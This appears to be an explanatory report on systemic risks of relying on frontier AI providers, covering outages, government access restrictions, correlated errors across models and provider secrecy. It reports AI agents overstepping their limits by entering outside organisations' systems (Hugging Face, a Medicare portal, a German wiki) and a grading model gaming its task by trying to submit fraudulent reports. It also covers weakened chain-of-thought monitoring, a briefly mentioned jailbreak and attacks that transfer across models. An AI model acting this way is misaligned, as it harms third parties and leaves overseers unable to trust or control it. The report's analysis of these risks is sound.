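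Two days earlier, unintended maintenance by an infrastructure provider had also interrupted logins for a total of about half an hour, OpenAI reported. Users who were already signed in could keep using the service.

Unlike the events of 3 September, these failures have known causes. They also show that counting AI companies can overstate the number of independent suppliers. If every request to two developers' models passes through the same network, an outage in that network cuts off both.

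### When someone withdraws access

Providers retire old models to free computing power for new ones. Customers usually get a better model, but their software may behave differently with it, so they have to repeat their tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After users complained, it restored the model for paying users within days. A provider can also cut off a single customer. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy.

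A government caused the broadest withdrawal so far. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences to offer its two most capable models to foreigners, wherever they lived, according to the University of Surrey. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted officials to a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that involved asking the model to read a program's code and find flaws. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same and that cybersecurity teams did it routinely. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Britain asked for an exemption, and the United States refused.

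The interruption lasted eighteen days, according to informationmatters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*. A service that is down 0.5 per cent of the time would take about ten years to accumulate that much downtime. But the order covered only the two newest models, so customers could switch to older ones.

Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, each approved by the federal government. According to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* from informationmatters, OpenAI said that the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices had asked for the limits because of concerns about cyberattacks and leaks to adversaries. Wider access came twelve days later. The limits delayed a new product, so no customer lost a model it already used.

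These restrictions created a shared risk that the backup arithmetic leaves out. A British hospital might buy from Anthropic and OpenAI, check that they use separate data centres and test that it can switch between them, but one decision in Washington could still affect both providers. Moving the machines to Britain would not necessarily help. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would keep running, though with some loss of quality.

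The American government may have had good security reasons for acting. But when a state blocks a dangerous model, it can also disrupt the work of everyone who depends on it. A rule that allows blocking could limit the damage by requiring notice or letting existing customers keep access for a time. The University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, because a commercial contract cannot bind the state that controls the supplier. It also wants the loss of frontier AI listed on national risk registers.

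### How much have customers lost?

Accounts of the 3 September outage give the hours lost but not the financial cost. Dai listed lost revenue, delayed decisions and breached service agreements as possible costs, without estimating them. Duke University's IT staff log, *AI* (2026), shows that staff were still monitoring OpenAI's services at 1:04 p.m. Eastern Time and closed the incident at 2:33 p.m., more than an hour and a half after OpenAI gave the all clear. An undated University of Iowa notice about an outage affecting Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini records no direct effect on campus users.

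Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that the Cabinet Office had commissioned an urgent assessment of what losing frontier models would do to Britain's economy and security. The June order had prompted the request, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had weeks to complete the assessment. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that a House of Commons committee had already warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology.

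The record largely supports the view that most outages so far have been short and tolerable. The worst of the 3 September disruption ended before noon in California, many incidents affect only some users or models, and OpenAI's API was available 99.94 per cent of the time over the 90 days that Notebookcheck examined. A law firm that cannot summarise contracts for two hours can usually do so later that day. Requiring every such firm to maintain a second supplier could easily cost more than the outages do.

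But the harm from an outage can grow faster than its length. A hospital whose note-taking tool stops for three hours can ask doctors to type their notes and catch up that evening. After eighteen days it may have a backlog that nobody can clear, especially if it has let go of the people who used to do the work. Short outages give little information about long ones, and may even make them worse if managers conclude that they no longer need a fallback. The tolerable record is a good argument against elaborate precautions for ordinary office work, but a weaker argument against them for hospitals, payments and other services where customers cannot wait.

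## Do models from rival providers make the same mistakes?

A customer with two providers can keep working through most outages, but the second model gives less protection against wrong answers if both models tend to be wrong in the same cases. Researchers first studied the simplest version of this problem, a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop.

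### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm works properly and is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or using an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

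Some invented figures show how the firms can end up worse off. Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. A firm's staff rank the outstanding candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and third 25 per cent. The algorithm is more accurate, at 55, 25 and 20 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person in the top two, which is 80 per cent of the time.

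If both firms use their own staff, the first firm finds the outstanding candidate half the time. When it fails, the second firm has a separate chance. It succeeds if its own list has the outstanding candidate first (50 per cent), or second behind the person its rival has just hired (12.5 per cent). The chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate is therefore:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8125

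The less accurate method gives a slightly better result because a fresh look can find someone the first firm missed. Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, as its own chance of hiring the outstanding candidate shows:

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| The algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40.0 per cent chance instead of 40.6. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

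Their general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on each must be better on average than its second name. The firm that hires second then prefers using a fresh ranking to taking the next name on its rival's list. Second, a firm must do better when the rival hiring first uses a less accurate method, because that rival leaves better people behind.

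Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the staff and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own staff. It would prefer a perfect algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it does equally well with either. At that accuracy, if both firms use the algorithm, each would do just as well by switching back to its own staff and, by the second condition, better still if its rival also switched. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both would still do better if neither did.

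The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire is about 0.551 when all the firms use the algorithm and 0.552 when none does. In a two-firm example, the loss is about 4 per cent. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, the firms gain by sharing it. Under one standard model of how ranking mistakes arise, sharing it makes no difference.

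*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later put a limit on the harm. When no firm can gain by changing its method alone, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable, however many firms and rankings there are. The proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as rankings depart from that assumption, and disappears if the departure is unlimited. The result is therefore least reassuring for a shared model with a systematic bias, the case that matters most for common exposure.

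### Why more opinions stop helping

The benefit of using models from several rival providers depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose n models each estimate the price of a house. Each model's errors average zero and have variance s<sup>2</sup> (the average squared error), and any two models' errors have correlation r. The errors are identical when r is 1, while an r of 0 means that knowing one model's error doesn't help predict another's.

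To find the variance of the average estimate, add s<sup>2</sup> for each of the n models and rs<sup>2</sup> for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, then divide by n<sup>2</sup>. This simplifies to:

s<sup>2</sup>[r + (1 − r)/n]

For 100 models with s<sup>2</sup> = 1, the variance is 0.01 when r = 0 and 0.307 when r = 0.3.

| Number of models | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.3 | Independent models that would do as well as those with r = 0.3 |
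|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3007 | 3.3 |

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows. The first term comes from errors that the models share, which averaging cannot cancel because they go in the same direction. With r = 0.3, going from 100 models to 1,000 lowers the variance by less than 0.01.

The last column of the table is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which cannot exceed 1/r. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

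Measured correlations can be higher than 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates, so thirty estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Asking one model thirty times was typically worth only 1.08, so using different models helped a little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models grading other models' answers was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of nearly 0.4.

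### Early measurements

Correlated errors matter most to people who need only one decision-maker to get things right. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent applicants. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If no applicant is rejected more than once, all ten get at least two offers, even though each company's error rate is still 20 per cent.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured shared failures by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. A score of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. To test whether shared training data raises the score, they trained simple prediction models on German credit records and US census surveys, using either the same records for every model or separate records from the same source. Sharing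 records generally raised the score but barely changed error rates, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

Their results for shared models were mixed. They adapted CLIP, a large image model, to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected these versions to fail on the same photographs more often than models trained from scratch, but found the opposite. For text, the overlap depended on how they adapted the shared model. Building two products on the same model therefore does not by itself determine how much their errors overlap.

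*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three years of results from commercial systems sold by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers. It covered eleven datasets, with three competing systems for each task. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, for example, the systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. With independent errors, all three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9 per cent.

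When one company improved its system, it did little to help the people whom every system failed. On average, only 10 per cent of a system's improvements were on cases that both its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected. When Amazon improved its system for judging the tone of Chinese restaurant reviews, it corrected 78 errors that its rivals shared but introduced 78 new shared errors.

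Some cases are harder than others, which would make even unrelated systems fail on the same ones. Toups and colleagues calculated that for difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly three and a half times as hard as average. They consider difficulty a partial explanation.

### Shared errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of language models' errors. It covers the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question from the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figure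 was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies. Accuracy mattered more on the leaderboard with 71 models, where a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by more than 5 percentage points and sharing a company raised it by about 2. On the leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a company mattered more, raising agreement by about 7 points, compared with about 1 point for accuracy.

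Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and they choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so they agree by chance on 65.3 per cent of questions. If they agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is 0.42, which is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

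Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to one another. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models used as graders also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. This bias weakens the common safeguard of having one company's model check another's work.

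Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for answering it correctly. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Neither study's main measure separates these cases from real shared mistakes.

More recent tests show that when models' mistakes overlap, a customer who asks several models and goes with the majority can do worse than one who uses the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a customer could not tell from the vote which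 one it was.

Average correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong in one set, and the same 6 of 200 in a harder one. A standard calculation from the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer joint failures, even with only one model from each provider. The counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but these rare joint failures matter more for systemic risk than the average overlap does.

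Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for diversity with groups of similar ability. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard test. On that test, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 and left more questions undecided.

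### A market of language-model traders

Shared errors can build up in a market because each trade moves the price that everyone else sees, whereas in a test one model's answer does not change the next question. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated market.

Ross and colleagues first gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in the stock's price relative to its true value, its recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Any sensible trader would buy a stock that costs $100 and is worth $120, so agreement on such trades doesn't indicate a shared error. They therefore used a regression to remove each model's response to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left, such as reactions to recent trends, across all 21 pairs of models.

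These remaining reactions matched more closely in pairs of more capable models. Average capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained between 48 and 58 per cent of the variation, depending on the measure of capability, and the effect of sharing a provider was not statistically significant. One model's remaining reactions had a variance of 0.021. By the variance formula above, averaging across more models could reduce this by only about half, to no less than 0.010.

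Next, Ross and colleagues ran a market in one stock for 100 rounds. The stock's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the others were copies of one language model that received a noisy signal of the true value. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, as they replaced more of the random traders with copies of the model.

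When the signal was honest, the models' similar behavior made the market more accurate, and tracking error fell steadily as the model's share of the market rose. With no random traders left, the error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three by general tests, but it did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

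In the last experiment, every model trader also saw eight pieces of market commentary in each round. All eight claimed that the signal overstated the stock's value by 25 to 30 per cent and told traders to use the lower figure. Tracking error now rose with the models' share of the market, and with only language models trading, it was five to seven times as high as with only random traders. Just 54 per cent of Haiku's trades and 42 per cent of Sonnet's moved the price towards the true value. With neutral commentary, all the models' trades had done so.

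Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not remove the main source of correlation. Their first reason is that capability predicted correlation in their results and a shared provider did not. Their second is that false information that reaches every trader affects them all, whoever built their models. The first reason is weaker because the experiment had only 21 pairs drawn from seven models and could easily have missed a moderate provider effect, and Kim and colleagues found one in much larger samples. Each simulated market also contained only one model besides the random traders, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would have held up better.

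It also did not include human traders, who might have believed eight unanimous reports too. Much of the failure came from giving everyone the same false reports, so different sources of information might have helped more than different models.

### Shared vulnerabilities

An attacker who finds a weakness in one model may be able to use it on others. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure this. They find the smallest number of attacks that would together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, and divide it by the number of models in the group. If the aim is to defeat all eight models in a group, the score is 1/8 when one attack works on all of them and 1 when each model needs its own attack.

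They used the measure to study distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. They trained eight models from five providers first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. They did the same with a less varied group of six models.

| Average number of attacks needed to defeat every model | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well |
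|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, five providers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, mostly from one family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Testing models one at a time can miss much of this change. In a third group, of ten small models, the score for defeating 85 per cent of the group fell by 15 per cent, while the models' average individual resistance fell by about 5 per cent.

These figures are estimates from small groups of models that the researchers deliberately trained on the same outputs, so they do not measure how vulnerable today's commercial models are as a group. But they raise a doubt about using open-weight models as a fallback. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that independent developers have already trained open models from five companies on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. A customer that runs such a model on its own machines avoids the Claude provider's outages, but the model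 may share some of Claude's weaknesses.

### From test results to real harm

None of these studies followed a shared mistake through to an actual loss. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "monoculture collapse" among the ways groups of AI agents can fail, and advise organisations to build evidence in stages, from simulations to limited use to wider use. By that standard, research on correlated errors is still at an early stage.

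The best-known figure, Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they do so across all answers. Suppose a hospital's two models each misread 4 per cent of scans, both are wrong on 2 per cent, and they give the same wrong reading in 60 per cent of those cases. They then make the same mistake on 1.2 per cent of all scans. If the hospital sends every disagreement to a doctor, it would miss errors on only that 1.2 per cent, instead of the 4 per cent it would miss with one model. The second model is less useful than an independent one, but it still exposes most of the first one's errors.

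For a shared mistake to cause widespread harm, many organisations must face the same kind of case, miss the error, and act on the answer before anyone raises the alarm. The harm must also add up, as when traders all sell the same stock. Kim and colleagues tested part of this in a simulation where 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of 60 applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. Employers with unrelated preferences would have left out fewer than 1 per cent, and employers who all ranked applicants identically would have left out 75 per cent. Using different models therefore prevented most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Some of those left out may have been unsuitable for the job.

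The same simulations support the argument that agreement between models is often a benefit. When each employer could make only one hire, employers did best with the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. Applicants got jobs they liked better, on average, when every employer used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Forcing variety can also increase errors. Suppose 100 clinics use a model with a 2 per cent error rate and a regulator makes half of them switch to one with a 6 per cent rate. Fewer clinics will fail at the same moment, but patients will suffer twice as many errors overall.

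Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another. Toups and colleagues compared two AI systems with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the doctors' mistakes overlapped more than the systems' did. The systems' joint failures were most pronounced for the darkest skin, while the doctors' showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two doctors are a very small sample, but their overlap is a reminder that the human alternative to AI seldom provides independent judgments. On creative tasks, however, language models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, according to research by Wenger and Kenett cited by Kim and colleagues.

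Customers also differ in the instructions, data and staff they use with a model. Changing the instructions alone seems to do little to reduce shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found about the same overlap with different prompts, and *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving a model several problem-solving strategies did not produce the expected gain. Separate data should help more, since two banks with different records on a borrower give the model different information.

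Human review may help most. If a shared error reaches 100 clinics and each clinic's reviewer has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching it, about 20 clinics will act on it instead of all 100. The benefit is smaller if the error is plausible enough to fool most reviewers, or if reviewers have stopped checking closely because the model is usually right.

A customer can measure some of this overlap by running two models on past cases with known outcomes and counting the cases both get wrong. But it cannot test them on a kind of case that has not yet occurred, and it usually cannot find out whether they were trained on the same data. Toups and colleagues suspected that shared data and components caused many of the failures they counted, but they knew too little about how the companies had built their systems to check.

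## What risk does secrecy about providers' operations add?

Customers usually cannot find out whether two rival models share training data, a data centre or a contractor. This is one form of opacity, which means that customers, regulators and researchers cannot see how a provider's models and operations work. Opacity can make outages and wrong answers more damaging, though it does not itself cause them. Customers who cannot see a shared dependency cannot price the risk or spread it. Outsiders take longer to notice a fault, and regulators who hear of several failures cannot tell whether the failures share a cause.

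### Two vendors and one hidden model

Suppose an insurer loses £20,000 for every hour it cannot process claims. Its claims software comes from vendor A and is down for 44 hours a year, so outages cost £880,000 a year. Vendor B offers an equally reliable product as a standby for £300,000 a year. If the two products failed independently, they would be down together for only about 13 minutes a year, and the standby would easily pay for itself.

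Both products run on the same frontier model, and faults in that model cause 40 of the 44 hours of downtime, so the standby helps only in the remaining four. Neither vendor mentions the model, and they may not know what each other uses.

| | What the insurer expects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Time without either product | 13 minutes a year | 40 hours a year |
| Cost of outages | About £4,000 | £800,000 |
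| Saving from the standby | About £876,000 | £80,000 |
| Saving minus vendor B's fee | £576,000 gain | £220,000 loss |

An insurer that thinks it has a working backup may also let go of the staff who could process claims by hand, which may be a bigger problem than the wasted fee. A company that sells cover against outages can make the same mistake. If it covers 500 such firms and assumes their outages are unrelated, it will expect a few claims at a time, but one failure of the shared model could bring 500 claims in a day.

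If short outages were frequent, the insurer would probably notice within a year that A and B fail together. It cannot learn about rare, long outages this way, and those do the most harm. Either vendor could also change models after the insurer had checked.

In August 2026, it came to light that two AI developers depended on the same contractor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a social network company said that Irregular, a contractor helping to test its model, had wrongly given the model access to the internet. Anthropic said the same mistake by Irregular had led to three cases in which its own models entered outside companies' systems. Anyone who treated the two developers as independent would have missed this shared contractor. Irregular says it has fixed the problem.

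### What customers know about the AI they buy

In the 2026 survey of British finance by the Bank of England and the FCA, 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought from third parties, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, according to Wraight. Limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting such systems for 34 per cent, and concerns about information security and operational resilience were for 40 per cent. Fifty-four per cent had difficulty applying their normal methods for managing model risk to vendors' models.

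These are firms' judgements of their own knowledge, and a bank does not need deep knowledge of everything it buys. A vendor's assurance can be good evidence about a single product, especially if the vendor pays when the assurance proves wrong, but it is poor evidence about the risk of many banks losing service at once. A vendor that promises 99.9 per cent availability to each of 50 banks can keep every promise even if all 50 lose service in the same hour. Compensation paid afterwards would not keep payments moving during the outage.

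Better contracts might help, but they take time to negotiate. At roundtables on AI, financial firms told the Bank of England (2026) that talks with vendors were slow because vendors differed in how well they knew the rules for regulated firms. Some expected the market to settle on minimum standards eventually. Several suggested the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree on them sooner.

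### What providers publish

Public documents fill only part of this gap. The broadest measure of what AI developers disclose is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford University. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they publish about their flagship models, from training data to economic impact. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports for scoring, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

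Each question in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is about a particular fact. For the question about the five largest sources of data from the developer's own products that it used to build the model, the report records the answer as "Not disclosed" and the score as zero.

The average score was 37 in October 2023, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The last two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers revised their questions in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For example, if three newcomers scoring 15 each joined ten companies averaging 58, the average would drop to 48 without any company becoming more secretive. But some individual scores also fell sharply. Meta's went from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, though the new questions may explain part of the drop.

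Companies differ so much in how much they disclose that secrecy looks largely like a choice. Stanford University (2025) reports that the highest scorers were around 75, the middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15. IBM came first, and companies that sell only to other businesses did considerably better than the rest. But IBM is not a leading supplier of frontier models, so its score does not prove that a frontier provider could disclose as much without helping its rivals.

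The index measures openness to the public, which is only loosely related to systemic risk. An early edition, for example, included a question about what developers pay the people who label their data, which matters for other reasons but would not help a hospital choose a backup. How people use models after release was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least in 2025. This gap matters more for systemic risk, because without usage data nobody outside a provider can count how many hospitals or banks depend on one model.

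### How long it took to learn of the 2026 incidents

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing went beyond what the company had authorised, and some entered other organisations' systems. Three of these incidents show how long outsiders can wait to hear of a problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the dates for the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises official documents that give the dates for the breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after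 agents took over a wiki* (2026) cover the third, on a German programming wiki.

| Incident | Began | When OpenAI knew | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later |
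| German wiki | Mid-May | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | Outside researchers published a report on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to the evidence. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

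The Medicare case took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record the breach, which it found in a review of billions of agent runs, and another 29 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The last nine were the government's own delay. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

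OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said it had not announced the incident because it resembled others it had already shared.

Later in September, OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for publishing such cases and conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest cases all dated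 from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

Much of the delay therefore came from failing to notice the incidents, and a duty to disclose would shorten only the time between noticing and telling. None of these incidents disabled a large number of customers. A fault in a product on sale might be found sooner because users would complain, but some faults are hard for users to see. If a bad update put two wrong doses a day into the records of each of 300 clinics, and the provider knew but waited 29 days to tell them, the wait would add 17,400 wrong doses to the records.

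### Models that outsiders cannot examine

No customer could have tested the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. It ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public models, as did the agent that breached the Medicare portal. Companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The Transparency Index scores flagship models, and customers can test only models that are on sale, so neither the index nor customer testing reveals much about unreleased models.

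Internal models can contribute to systemic risk directly, by acting on systems outside the company, or indirectly, through the products they help to build. Developers use some models to grade the work of others during training. In the latest of OpenAI's 19 cases, a grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. If a faulty grader helps to train several products, they might all pick up the same flaw, and customers who bought different products would have no way to trace it. This is plausible, but none of the cases published so far shows it happening across a product range.

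Even the developer may struggle to monitor its own model. Companies do this partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much this text could reveal about possible misbehaviour. Full access to OpenAI's files would not solve this problem.

Outside investigators can examine an internal model only on the company's terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, which excluded a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR depend on the companies'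 goodwill for access and so cannot be fully independent.

METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and twice invited METR's team back after it raised questions or reported gaps. The report was much more informative than an account from OpenAI alone would have been, but METR could not establish whether the company had fixed the underlying problems.

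### One fault or six?

A regulator that cannot see which model lies behind each product may mistake a common fault for several small ones. Suppose six hospitals report in the same week that their software has begun to leave allergies out of patients' records. They use six different products, so the regulator asks each vendor to investigate. Now suppose every report also has to name the underlying model, and all six name one that 30 per cent of hospitals use. If the faults were unrelated, the chance of this would be:

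0.3<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.0007

That is about 1 in 1,400. The regulator would have strong grounds to warn every hospital that uses the model, without waiting for six separate investigations.

Knowing which model each hospital used can also prevent a false alarm. If the six hospitals named five different models, a fault in one model would be unlikely to explain all six cases. Without that information, other hospitals might switch off working systems as a precaution. After the outages of 3 September, customers still could not tell whether Claude and Grok had failed for the same reason.

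Different authorities may also receive different information about the same problem. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but did not say when. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that misbehaviour that breaches no system and does no measurable harm doesn't fit cleanly into any of the reporting categories in the EU's code of practice. A regulator could therefore fail to notice a series of near misses with the same cause.

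### Reasons to keep secrets

Security is the strongest reason for some delay, because publishing a flaw before the owner has fixed it helps attackers. OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software lets it publish a flaw if, for example, the owner gives permission, there is evidence that attackers are already using it, or the owner does not respond. Albanese similarly suggested that national security was the reason Australia had not released its full review of how it handles AI-driven cyber incidents. Security concerns support telling the owner before the public, but they do little to justify keeping the owner waiting. OpenAI may, however, have needed part of the 29 days to confirm what its agent had done.

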